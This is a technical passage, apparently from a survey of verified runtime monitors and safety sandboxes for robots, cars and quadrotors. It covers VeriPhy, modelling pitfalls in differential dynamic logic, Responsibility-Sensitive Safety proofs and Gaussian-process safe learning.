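| Interval arithmetic | A verdict of "true" or "false" on rounded numbers is also correct for the real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Source code in the language CakeML | The code behaves like the sandbox | HOL4 |
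| Machine code | The compiled program behaves like the source code | HOL4 |

KeYmaera X may contain errors, so VeriPhy exports the proofs step by step to a separate checker, which Bohrer and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL. The sandbox proofs have around 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the robot below takes 6.5 seconds.

### The model and its sandbox

The example is a small robot driving down a corridor towards an obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, V its top speed and ε the longest time between control cycles.

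```
ctrl   =  ( ?(d ≥ εV);  v := *;  ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)   ∪   v := 0 );   t := 0
plant  =  { d′ = −v, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
```

The robot may always stop, and it may choose any speed up to V if it has room to drive at top speed for a whole cycle. The safety condition is d ≥ 0. In the model the robot changes speed instantly, which is nearly true for a slow robot with good brakes.

The sandbox runs any external controller and checks the speed it proposes. If the proposal fails the controller monitor, the sandbox sets the speed to zero instead. After the robot has moved, the sandbox checks the new sensor readings with a *plant monitor*, a model monitor that covers only the physical part of the cycle:

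```
controller monitor   (d ≥ εV  ∧  0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  ∨  v⁺ = 0
plant monitor        0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)
```

(The full controller monitor also checks that the constants are not negative, that the stopwatch is back at zero and that the controller has not altered the distance.)

The plant monitor checks that the robot still has room to continue at its present speed until the cycle's time limit. This condition comes from the safety proof and is looser than requiring the exact distance d − vt⁺.

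This condition does not include the old distance. If somebody puts a box in the robot's way and the distance drops from 70 to 30 centimetres in one cycle, the monitor accepts the change even though the model does not account for it. This is harmless because the controller bases its new decision on the 30 centimetres.

A robot that fails to stop is more of a problem. Once the sandbox has ordered a speed of zero, the distance condition becomes d⁺ ≥ 0, so a robot that keeps rolling on a slippery floor passes the check until the distance reading falls below zero. As on the wet road, the readings contain evidence of weak brakes, but this monitor does not use it.

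### Rounding and false alarms

Like ModelPlex, VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval. VeriPhy's intervals have 32-bit integers as their ends. To add two intervals, it adds the lower ends and the upper ends. If a result is too large for 32 bits, that end becomes infinite, which is still a correct bound.

A comparison can now have three outcomes. The statement a ≥ b is true if the lower end of a is at least the upper end of b, and false if the upper end of a is below the lower end of b. Otherwise it is unknown.

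Suppose the robot's top speed is 25 centimetres per second and a cycle lasts at most 0.22 seconds, so it needs 5.5 centimetres of room. To make the rounding visible, suppose the processor can store only whole centimetres. The required 5.5 centimetres then becomes the interval from 5 to 6. The last column shows what would happen if a program dropped the decimals.

| True distance | Correct decision | Interval for d | d ≥ εV with intervals | d ≥ εV without decimals |
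|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 cm | may drive | 6 to 7 | true | 6 ≥ 5, true |
| 5.8 cm | may drive | 5 to 6 | unknown | 5 ≥ 5, true |
| 5.3 cm | must stop | 5 to 6 | unknown | 5 ≥ 5, true |
| 3.9 cm | must stop | 3 to 4 | false | 3 ≥ 5, false |

The sandbox treats "unknown" like "false" and stops the robot. At 5.8 centimetres, stopping is a false alarm, since the robot had 3 millimetres to spare. At 5.3 centimetres, stopping is correct, while the program without decimals would miss the departure and let the robot drive on. The interval check cannot make that mistake as long as the intervals contain the true values, because it returns "true" only if the least favourable values satisfy the comparison.

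Longer formulas can cause further false alarms, because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of a variable as if they were independent. Let x lie between 1 and 2, and y between 0 and 1. Then x ≤ x + y always holds, but the two sides have the intervals 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. These overlap, so the answer is unknown. (Bohrer and colleagues use the same example and give the answer as true, which does not follow from their own rule.)

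Rounding hardly matters on the actual robot, which measures distance in micrometres, speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds. The required room is therefore exactly 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres. The largest distance in the experiments, 75 centimetres, needs only 20 of the 32 bits.

*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) handles rounding differently, by bounding the error of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It compiles a monitor for another ground robot, derived from a model with a KeYmaera X proof. The monitor compares the distance to an obstacle with a quadratic function of the robot's speed, much like the condition for the car and the wall. For speeds up to 20 metres per second and coordinates within 5 kilometres of the origin, the paper bounds the rounding error at 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres on one side of the comparison and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ metres on the other. The compiled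 monitor returns "safe" only if the distance exceeds the requirement by more than the sum of these bounds, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres.

This margin is about a billionth of a millimetre, so it causes almost no unnecessary stops. But the margin depends on an error analysis for this particular formula, while VeriPhy's interval theorem covers any formula the sandbox can contain. The HELIX proof also ends at LLVM IR, an intermediate language that another compiler must translate into machine code.

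### The compiled program and what it still relies on

CakeML is a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. In VeriPhy's CakeML program, the sandbox is a loop that interacts with the outside world through six functions. They fetch the constants, read the sensors, get a decision from the external controller, send commands to the motors, check whether to stop, and report a violation.

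If the plant monitor's verdict is "false" or "unknown", the program leaves the loop and returns control to the user's code, which may attempt an unverified recovery. A late cycle also fails this check, and a pause to free memory can easily make a cycle late. The sandbox therefore frees memory in every cycle, which keeps the delay predictable.

The final theorem covers runs that meet the starting conditions, never fail the plant monitor, do not run out of memory and end when the stop function says so. It states that the robot is then in a safe state, on the following assumptions:

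- **Sensors and motors.** The theorem assumes that the sensor function returns the true values and that the motors carry out their commands. The CakeML stage gives every reading an interval of zero width, so it assumes exact sensors. Wider intervals could express sensor error, but Bohrer and colleagues leave this as a possibility.
- **Constants.** Somebody has to supply V and ε, and also any allowance for stopping distance. The program can detect a cycle longer than ε, but it cannot tell whether the allowance is large enough for the floor.
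- **The computer.** The processor has to execute instructions as the CakeML proof assumes, and the external controller must be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.
- **The proof tools.** The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines, have to be correct. So do the hand translation of definitions between them, a small parser, and the solver that settles questions of real arithmetic.

The users write the driver code in C, and an ordinary mistake there can make everything that relies on it ineffective. The article's sample sensor function stores the distance first in a list and the time second. It misspells the list's name once, which a C compiler would catch, but the compiler would not catch the error if the two readings were swapped.

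### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the compiled sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a robot kit based on the Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed is 25 centimetres per second, and it needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from that speed. The sensed distance includes an allowance for this stopping distance, so the robot behaves almost as if it stopped instantly. A control cycle takes 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the laser distance sensor has only a slow Python driver.

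The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. One controller was correct, and the other was deliberately faulty, jumping to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

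The sensor can be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and the robot's stopping point leaves a margin of roughly that size. The sensor also detects only about 94% of obstacles. If it misses one and reports 200 centimetres of free space, both monitors accept the reading, because the plant monitor sets no upper limit on the new distance. The robot can then drive another 5.5 centimetres before the next reading.

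In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues added sensor disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. Small disturbances did not trigger the plant monitor, but large ones and the malicious obstacle did. According to the article's text, the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but according to the caption of the plotted runs, the environment caused a collision. Either outcome is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees nothing after a plant alarm. The researchers conclude that false alarms were not excessive, but they show individual runs rather than an alarm rate.

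### Following waypoints at higher speed

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates and drives through curves, a harder case than a robot that drives straight ahead and stops almost instantly. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a position, a range of permitted speeds and the curvature k of the path leading to it. Each path is a straight line or a circular arc. No real car follows an arc exactly, so the model widens the path into a band and the waypoint into a disc, both with a tolerance r.

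The safety theorem states that whenever the vehicle is inside the disc, its speed is within the permitted range. The proof's invariant also keeps the vehicle within the band. The model does not include obstacles, so avoiding them depends on the planner choosing safe waypoints.

Let u be the upper speed limit at the waypoint and b the braking deceleration. On a straight path, the controller may choose an acceleration a if the speed stays below u for the next cycle, or if there is enough room to slow down afterwards:

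```
distance  ≥  vε + aε²/2 + ((v + aε)² − u²)/(2b) + r
```

This is the condition for the car and the wall, except that the robot has to slow to u instead of stopping, and the tolerance r is added. For v = 10 metres per second, u = 5, a = 2, b = 5, ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the required distance is 9.9 metres. In a curve, the inner edge of the band is shorter than the outer edge, so everything except r is multiplied by (1 + |k|r)². A curve with a radius of 10 metres raises the required distance to 11.8 metres. The controller has to meet a similar condition for the lower limit.

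A vehicle could stay safe by never moving, so Bohrer and colleagues also prove that the rules allow it to reach the waypoint. After any run of the model, some further run gets there at a permitted speed, provided that the vehicle is still moving forward and has not passed the waypoint. A particular controller may still fail to reach the waypoint.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and the second proof took 589, while the prover carried out tens or hundreds of thousands of smaller steps automatically. Because the tolerance, cycle length and accelerations are symbols in the proofs, the same proofs apply to other vehicles with different values.

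The tests took place in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own, more detailed vehicle physics. The three courses were a rectangle with medium turns, a slow course with tight turns, and a large clover-shaped track with wide, fast curves. The "bang-bang" controller always steered hard left or hard right. Three proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, tuned for different speeds, steered in proportion to the error in position and heading. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The tolerance was 1 metre. Each cell in the table gives the average speed in metres per second, then the plant monitor's failure rate.

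| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 4.3; 36.8% | 3.78; 18.6% | did not finish |
| PD 1 | 6.32; 8.23% | 3.95; 3.95% | 29.5; 66% |
| PD 2 | 7.16; 8.5% | 4.43; 6.8% | 29.5; 66% |
| PD 3 | 12.6; 14% | 4.69; 11% | 29.5; 66% |
| Human | 9.92; 41.3% | 9.66; 21.1% | 28.9; 48% |

The controller monitor failed far less often, at most 4.7% of the time and usually about 1% or less. Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations in any run.

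Faster driving led to more plant alarms. On the rectangle, PD 3 drove twice as fast as PD 1 and had 1.7 times its failure rate. In the tight turns, driving 19% faster nearly tripled the rate. All the runs used the monitor, so these figures compare the controllers but don't show how much the monitor reduces speed.

Bohrer and colleagues attribute the plant failures to tracking error and to physics that the model leaves out. The model's vehicle follows a perfect arc as soon as the controller picks a curvature, but the simulated car does not. Poor steering also appears to contribute. On the rectangle, the plant monitor failed 8% of the time for PD 1 and 41% of the time for the human, although both drove the same simulated car. Poor steering is part of the plant in this model, so a plant alarm may reflect the driver more than the surroundings.

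The clover results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. At 29.5 metres per second, about 106 kilometres per hour, the guarantees did not apply for two-thirds of the drive. The car stayed safe during that time, but the theorem does not explain why. The speed is also puzzling because the fallback is full braking, and a car that braked hard after two out of three checks could not have averaged 29.5 metres per second. Perhaps the fallback did not act on every alarm in these runs, but the article does not say.

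A wider tolerance would trigger fewer alarms, but the planner would have to keep a wider band free of obstacles. The tolerance also has to allow for any sensor error, which AirSim did not simulate and the formal guarantee does not cover.

### Later work

Follow-up work replaced the logic beneath the toolchain with one for *hybrid games*, in which the controller plays against its environment and must win whatever the environment does. The logic is constructive, so a proof contains a winning strategy that a computer can carry out. According to *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, the change led to more robust implementations and a wider range of models. In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer introduced Kaisar, the first language and tool for writing such proofs, which people previously had to write by hand in a low-level notation.

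Other researchers have extended the waypoint task to learned controllers. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues) models a vehicle that must arrive with a given heading as well as a given speed. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) addresses what should happen after an alarm. Its monitor checks short-term and long-term safety separately, using both theorem proving and reachability analysis. A car may temporarily lose its long-term guarantee as long as it remains safe in the short term, while a fallback controller that plans ahead steers it back to long-term safety. Lin and colleagues tested this in a racing-car simulator, where the car had to avoid obstacles and the edge of the track.

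## Automated driving: when the model assumes the hazard away

The robot's monitors are only as useful as the model behind them. A safety proof covers every run of a model, but the model's author decides which runs it includes. If a test in the hybrid program discards the runs in which the controller causes a crash, a faulty controller can be proved safe.

In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues show how easily a model can exclude a hazard by assumption, using the example of a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle.

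### A controller that needs the obstacle to move

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and p the position of the obstacle. The safety condition is x ≤ p. Any software may do the ordinary driving by requesting an acceleration a between −b and A. A safety controller checks the request and can override it with emergency braking at a rate B > b.

```
env    =  p := *;  ?(p − x ≥ v²/(2b))
aux    =  a := *;  ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
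ctrl   =  if not (p − x ≥ vε + Aε²/2) then a := −B
plant  =  t := 0;  { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
```

The first line places the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car room to stop. This looks reasonable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The error is in the safety controller, which checks that the car will stay short of the obstacle for one more cycle, but not that it will then have room to stop.

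Suppose the car is at rest, the obstacle is 1 metre ahead, and a cycle lasts 1 second. The maximum acceleration A is 2 metres per second squared and ordinary braking b is 3. The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. Even full acceleration would take the car only 1 metre, so the safety controller permits the request. A second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 metres per second. If emergency braking is 5, the car needs 0.32 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second.

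The crash never happens in the model because the next cycle starts with `env`, which now requires at least 0.54 metres of room. If the obstacle has not moved, this test fails and the model discards the run. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped at least 0.44 metres further away. KeYmaera X therefore accepts a proof that the car never passes the obstacle, with x ≤ p as the invariant. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller because its safety depends on the obstacle moving out of the way.

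### Why the alarm comes too late

A runtime monitor built from this model detects the problem only after the car has accelerated. The controller monitor accepts the request for 1.8 because the verified controller permits it. After the first cycle, the model monitor also accepts the car's motion because it matches the equations. The check on the obstacle assumption is the first to fail, at the start of the second cycle. By then the fallback has 0.1 metres to stop the car.

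The prediction monitor, which stopped the excessive order in the water tank, would not help here. The invariant is x ≤ p, and it still holds after the next cycle because the car has not yet reached the obstacle.

The tank overflowed because of a pipe that was missing from the model. In the driving example, the brakes, sensors and obstacle all behave as the designers expected, but the controller itself causes the state that the model excludes. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem on control violations does not apply either, because the controller never chooses a forbidden action.

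### A safety controller with nothing to do

In a second faulty model, Selvaraj and colleagues keep the same safety controller but assume that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. Since `env` guarantees at least that much room, the car cannot reach the obstacle, whatever the safety controller does. The proof still succeeds if the safety controller is deleted from the model, so it provides no evidence about that controller.

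The added assumption is also far too strict. A car at rest has a braking distance of zero, so the driving software is not allowed to request any acceleration. The model starts with the car at rest, so the car never moves.

Real driving software would break this assumption constantly. With the numbers above, a car travelling at a steady 5 metres per second covers 5 metres in the next cycle, but its braking distance is only 4.2 metres. A monitor that includes the assumption fires even on an empty road, and the fallback brakes unnecessarily, a risk that Selvaraj and colleagues mention. The unnecessary braking at least makes the error visible in operation, whereas the exploiting controller may show no sign of trouble until it encounters a parked car.

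### Two extra proofs

The remedy is to prove two more statements along with the safety theorem. J is again the invariant, and p⁺ is the obstacle's next position.

```
the obstacle may stay put    J ∧ p ≤ p⁺  →  ⟨env⟩ (p = p⁺)      in every state
the controller is needed     J ∧ ⟨env; aux; plant⟩ ¬J           in some state
```

In the first statement, the designer lists the changes the environment must always be free to make. For this car, the obstacle may stay where it is or move away. Whenever the invariant holds, the model must contain a run with each of these changes. The second statement omits the safety controller from the program, and at least one run must then break the invariant.

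If the invariant is x ≤ p, the first statement is false. The state with the car 0.1 metres from the obstacle satisfies x ≤ p, but `env` cannot leave the obstacle there. The invariant must therefore imply the assumption about the environment, and the simplest candidate is the assumption itself, v² ≤ 2b(p − x). The faulty controller does not preserve this stronger invariant, so its safety proof correctly fails.

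The corrected controller also accounts for the distance needed to stop after the next cycle, using the car-and-wall condition from the Simplex section. In the example, it requires 1.67 metres instead of 1, so the car stays at rest. The table shows which combinations KeYmaera X can prove.

| Controller and assumptions | Invariant | Extra statement | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | x ≤ p | none | yes |
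| Exploiting controller | x ≤ p | obstacle may stay put | no |
| Exploiting controller | v² ≤ 2b(p − x) | obstacle may stay put | no |
| Over-strict assumption | x ≤ p | none | yes |
| Over-strict assumption | x ≤ p | controller is needed | no |
| Corrected controller | x ≤ p | both | no |
| Corrected controller | v² ≤ 2b(p − x) | both | yes |

The second-to-last row shows that a failed check does not by itself mean the controller is bad. The invariant may simply be too weak.

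The remedy works for a stationary obstacle. The controller monitor now blocks the request for 1.8 before the car moves, and as long as the brakes achieve at least b, the car never causes a state that the model excludes. But the result depends on the designer's list of changes, which doesn't include an oncoming cyclist. The corrected car is allowed to drive if it can stop before the cyclist's current position, and the model still discards the runs in which the cyclist keeps coming until there is too little room. The second statement is also weak because a single run in which the controller matters satisfies it, so a model that excludes nearly every hazard could still pass.

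### A test at the end of the cycle

A single extra test can also remove the dangerous runs from a model, as Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) describe in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*. Suppose a car is moving at 2 metres per second, the obstacle is 0.62 metres ahead, and the driving software requests braking at 3 metres per second squared. A careless formula for the required room adds the distance covered in a full second (0.5 metres) to the emergency stopping distance from the speed at the end of that second (0.1 metres). The total is 0.6 metres, so the formula permits the request. However, the speed at the end is −1 metre per second, which means the formula assumes that the car has begun to reverse. A real car would take two-thirds of a second and 0.67 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle.

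KeYmaera X rejects a proof with this formula because the plant may stop at any moment within the cycle, including when the car passes the obstacle. A modeller who wants the controller to run exactly once per second might add the test `?(t = ε)` after the plant. The proof then succeeds even though the formula is wrong. The car cannot reverse in the model, so no run with this braking lasts the full second, and the test discards every such run.

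The same paper turns each assumption of its models into a requirement on some other component. For example, the software that assesses the traffic must never report a critical position closer than the car's emergency braking distance. Software alone cannot guarantee this if a child runs into the road. The requirement therefore also restricts where the car may drive and sets a minimum range for its sensors, and somebody has to check both conditions separately.

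### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of collision-avoidance rules that Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving cars. Strauss and Mitsch formalised its rules for distances along a lane in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023). While two cars are a safe distance apart, each may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. When they are closer than that, they must carry out a "proper response". If one car is following another, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b, while the front car may do anything except brake harder than B. If the cars are driving towards each other, both must brake.

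For a rear car at speed v₁, a front car at speed v₂ and a reaction time ρ, the safe distance is

```
v₁ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v₁ + Aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)
```

or zero if this is negative. The rear car may accelerate at its maximum rate A for the whole reaction time and then brake only gently, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 1, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the safe distance is 56.5 metres.

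The invariant is that the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's. Quantifier elimination could in principle finish the proof automatically, but the formulas were too complicated for it to do so in reasonable time. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved smaller inequalities that match terms of the safe distance with terms of the cars' equations of motion.

They also proved that the distance is minimal. If the cars start any closer, some run leads to a collision. This statement, written with angle brackets, shows that the rule requires no more distance than necessary and confirms that the hazard is present in the model.

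That confirmation is useful because the published formulas contain two sign errors that a safety proof would not expose. As printed, the starting condition gives the separation the wrong sign, so the cars would have to start at the same point. The proper response for following cars lacks a minus sign, which would force a moving front car to speed up. The article's prose gives the intended rules, so these are probably misprints. The safety theorem would be provable even with both errors, because they only exclude possible runs. The proof that the distance is minimal would generally fail if the front car had to speed up.

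The rules still do not account for some hazards. If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, its deceleration is far above B, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 14 metres per second. The proofs also leave out sideways movement, so they do not cover a car that cuts in from another lane.

### From rules to a program

The RSS rules permit many accelerations, but a program has to use a specific one. Strauss and Mitsch connect the program to the rules by *refinement*. A program α refines a program β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach. Any safety property of β then holds for α too. Their example is a test controller in which the rear car always accelerates at A and the front car always brakes at B. Both values are within the limits for free driving, so the refinement proof is short.

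A second step translates the chosen program into Python. Strauss and Mitsch prove that the Python program reaches only states that the hybrid program can reach. The code is therefore safe if the model is, and a crash found while testing the code of an unverified model is also possible in that model. The proof treats Python's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, an assumption that VeriPhy's intervals could remove. The translation covers assignments, choices and loops but not differential equations, so the simulated physics must be compared with the model separately.

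### Monitors as test oracles

Strauss and Mitsch use ModelPlex monitors as test oracles, which decide whether a simulated driving test has passed. Their monitor accepts a control decision if the cars are at a safe distance and both accelerations are within the limits, or if the cars are too close and both follow the proper response. When the monitor rejects a decision, it identifies the condition that failed, which gives more help in finding the cause than checking only whether the cars collided.

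In one test, a rear car with a faulty controller accelerated as hard as its own rules allowed. The monitor raised an alarm when the car kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun to brake. The cars later collided. Unlike the alarm for the exploiting controller, this one came early enough that starting the proper response immediately would have prevented the collision, because the safe distance already includes the room needed to stop.

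Another test varied the reaction time, ρ, of two cars driving towards each other. The cars stopped much closer together with ρ = 1 than with ρ = 6. The researchers designed the scenarios for these demonstrations themselves and gave no count of how many faults the method finds or misses.

Strauss and Mitsch also propose treating a collision without an earlier alarm as a sign that the model itself is wrong. This test would miss the exploiting controller if the monitor includes the assumption about the obstacle, because an alarm then comes a fraction of a second before the crash. A stricter test would switch to the fallback at the alarm and check whether the car still crashes.

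A simulator can also leave out the hazard. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares a verified model of highway driving with the simulator supplied for the same case study. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" command only lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The simulator also produced false crashes. In some cases, a car crashed despite emergency braking, but not when the researchers calculated its motion in smaller time steps.

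Front cars in the simulator rarely braked hard, so training there did little to teach a neural network to respond. When Prebet and colleagues made the front car brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor derived from the verified model, it crashed in none, because the model allows the front car to brake at full force at any time.

Prebet and colleagues used the model as a shield, but the simulator departed from it so often that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore checked only whether each state satisfied the invariant. This weaker check kept the shield active but, as on the wet road, it cannot detect weak brakes in time.

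## A quadrotor: revising the disturbance bound in flight

In the cases so far, engineers fixed the disturbance bound before the system ran. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that estimates the bound from its own measurements and keeps testing it during operation. The researchers designed the system for robots that learn a controller by trial and error, and tested it on quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) flying close to the floor.

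### Safety as a game

The model covers vertical flight only. Let x₁ be the altitude, x₂ the vertical speed and u the motor command, from 0 to 1.

```
x₁′  =  x₂
x₂′  =  k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)
```

The constants k and k₀ describe the motors. The disturbance d(x) is the vertical acceleration that the model leaves out, and it may depend on altitude and speed. The model contains only a bound on it, a set D(x) of possible values for each state. The vehicle must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

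Fisac and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. The controller chooses thrust to keep the vehicle as far as possible from the floor and ceiling, and the disturbance takes any value in D(x) to drive it into one of them. A controller that keeps the vehicle safe against the worst disturbance within the bound also keeps it safe against any other disturbance within the bound. The value of the game, V(x), is the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the vehicle will ever have if both players play perfectly from state x. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*, the largest recoverable region for this bound.

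To find V, a computer solves a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

```
0  =  min{ l(x) − V(x,t),   ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ( ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) ) }

V(x,T)  =  l(x)
```

Here l(x) is the vehicle's present distance to the nearer surface, and f is the right-hand side of the equations of motion. The computer starts at a final time T, when V equals l(x), and works backwards over a grid of states. The first term keeps V from exceeding l(x), since the smallest distance during a flight cannot be greater than the present distance. The second term describes how V changes when the controller raises it, and the disturbance lowers it, as fast as each can. For a large enough T, V no longer depends on time inside the safe set.

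Near the floor, V is the vehicle's altitude minus the distance it needs to stop falling. Suppose full thrust accelerates the vehicle upwards at 4 metres per second squared, and the disturbance can reduce that by up to 1.5. A vehicle falling at 2 metres per second then needs 2²/(2 · 2.5) = 0.8 metres to stop. At an altitude of 1 metre, V is 0.2 and the vehicle is in the safe set. If the disturbance can reduce the acceleration by 2.5, stopping takes 1.33 metres, V is −0.33, and the same state is outside the safe set.

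As in Simplex, the learned controller flies the quadrotor while V is positive, and the fallback takes over when V reaches zero. The fallback always chooses the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance.

The safe set also contains smaller, nested safe sets. From any state with V ≥ 0.3, for example, the fallback can keep the vehicle at least 0.3 metres from both surfaces. Fisac and colleagues prove that the fallback can keep the real vehicle inside such a region if the bound is correct along the region's edge, even if it is wrong everywhere else. The vehicle cannot leave without crossing the edge, where the fallback can hold it back. A vehicle whose model is wrong near the floor may therefore still have a valid guarantee higher up.

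### How the system learns and tests the bound

The runtime part repeats the following steps:

1. **Measure.** The system estimates the vehicle's actual acceleration and subtracts the acceleration the model predicts without a disturbance. The difference is a noisy measurement of d at the current state.
2. **Fit.** A *Gaussian process* turns these measurements into an estimate for every state. It is a probability distribution over functions, and it assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. For each state it gives an expected disturbance and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where there are few measurements nearby.
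3. **Set the bound.** The new D(x) extends from 1.96σ below the expected value to 1.96σ above it, which gives a 95% probability of containing the true disturbance at that state.
4. **Solve the game again.** This produces a new safe set and a new fallback. It can take seconds or minutes, so the system continues to use the old ones in the meantime.
5. **Test the old bound.** Each new measurement updates the Gaussian process, and the system recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound in use.
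6. **Respond.** If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the fallback takes over, even if V is still positive.

For a single disturbance, the probability in step 5 is

```
λ(x)  =  Φ( (d₊ − m)/s )  −  Φ( (d₋ − m)/s )
```

where d₋ and d₊ are the ends of the bound, m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

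Suppose the Gaussian process predicts no disturbance at some altitude, with σ = 0.5 metres per second squared. The bound is then ±0.98. New measurements suggest a downward push. The threshold is 0.8. s stays at 0.5, a simplification that Fisac and colleagues also use in their experiments.

| Updated estimate of the push | Confidence λ in the bound | Who flies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Learned controller |
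| 0.3 | 0.91 | Learned controller |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | Fallback |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | Fallback |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | Fallback |

The system rejects the bound of ±0.98 when its estimate of the push reaches about 0.56, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the true push is outside the bound. Near the floor, the fallback raises V by climbing. If the measurements fit the model again at the higher altitude, the learned controller resumes control.

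An earlier version, described by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), shrinks the safe set explicitly. It scores the latest reading by its distance from the edge of the bound, from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. With a bound of ±0.98, a reading of 0.9 scores 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the system raises the minimum permitted V to the current V. If V is 0.3 at that moment, the fallback takes over at 0.3 instead of 0 from then on. Later readings can raise the minimum further, but only a new disturbance model resets it.

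### The flights

In the first experiment, the learned controller began with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The fallback applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The two controllers alternated rapidly for a while, but after about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb towards its target. After 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The disturbance bound stayed at ±1.5 metres per second squared throughout, without any validation.

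The interruptions slowed the learning, because flights under the fallback reveal little about how the learned controller would have performed. Akametalu and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty for low V to the learning objective. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the penalty sped up learning and reduced the number of interventions.

The next experiment tested what happens when the system learns a bad bound. After 10 seconds of flight, the Gaussian process had too little data and produced a safe set that was too large. Soon after the system switched to this set, which took about 2 seconds to compute, the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the new bound, and the fallback repeatedly kept the vehicle from descending. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the previous two in size, and the interventions for lost confidence stopped.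 The validation step had protected the vehicle from an error in the learned bound while the surroundings stayed the same.

To create an unexpected disturbance, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. It blew mostly sideways. The vehicle used part of its control effort to stay level, which appeared in the vertical model as an unexplained force that grew stronger near the floor. The bound was fixed at ±2 metres per second squared, which had amply covered the model's errors before.

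Without validation, the quadrotor hit the ground several times, even though the fallback was active at the edge of the safe set. With validation, confidence fell as the vehicle descended into the airflow, and the fallback kept it out of that region for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each condition, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not give a failure rate.

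Akametalu and colleagues had made a similar comparison, with an initial disturbance bound ten times smaller than in their other tests. Without validation, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With validation, it kept shrinking its safe set until it reached the state with the highest V, where it waited for a new model.

### What the probability means

The 95% applies to each state separately, not to the whole edge of a safe set at once. If the edge had 20 independent points, the probability that the bound holds at all of them would be 36%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but it is difficult to calculate.

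Fisac and colleagues define a global confidence, the probability that the bound holds along the entire edge of at least one safe set the vehicle is still inside. A threshold on this confidence gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for all time. However, the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at once, so the experiments use the local confidence λ. This guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the fallback can keep V from decreasing at the current moment. They call λ a useful heuristic for staying out of unexplored regions.

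Both figures depend on the Gaussian process being a good description of the disturbance:

- **Smoothness.** The process has parameters for how quickly the disturbance varies with altitude and speed, and the system fits them to past data. If a narrow jet of air lies between two measured altitudes, the process may confidently predict calm air there.
- **Noise.** The theory assumes independent Gaussian measurement errors and a fully known state. In the experiments, a motion-capture system supplied the state.
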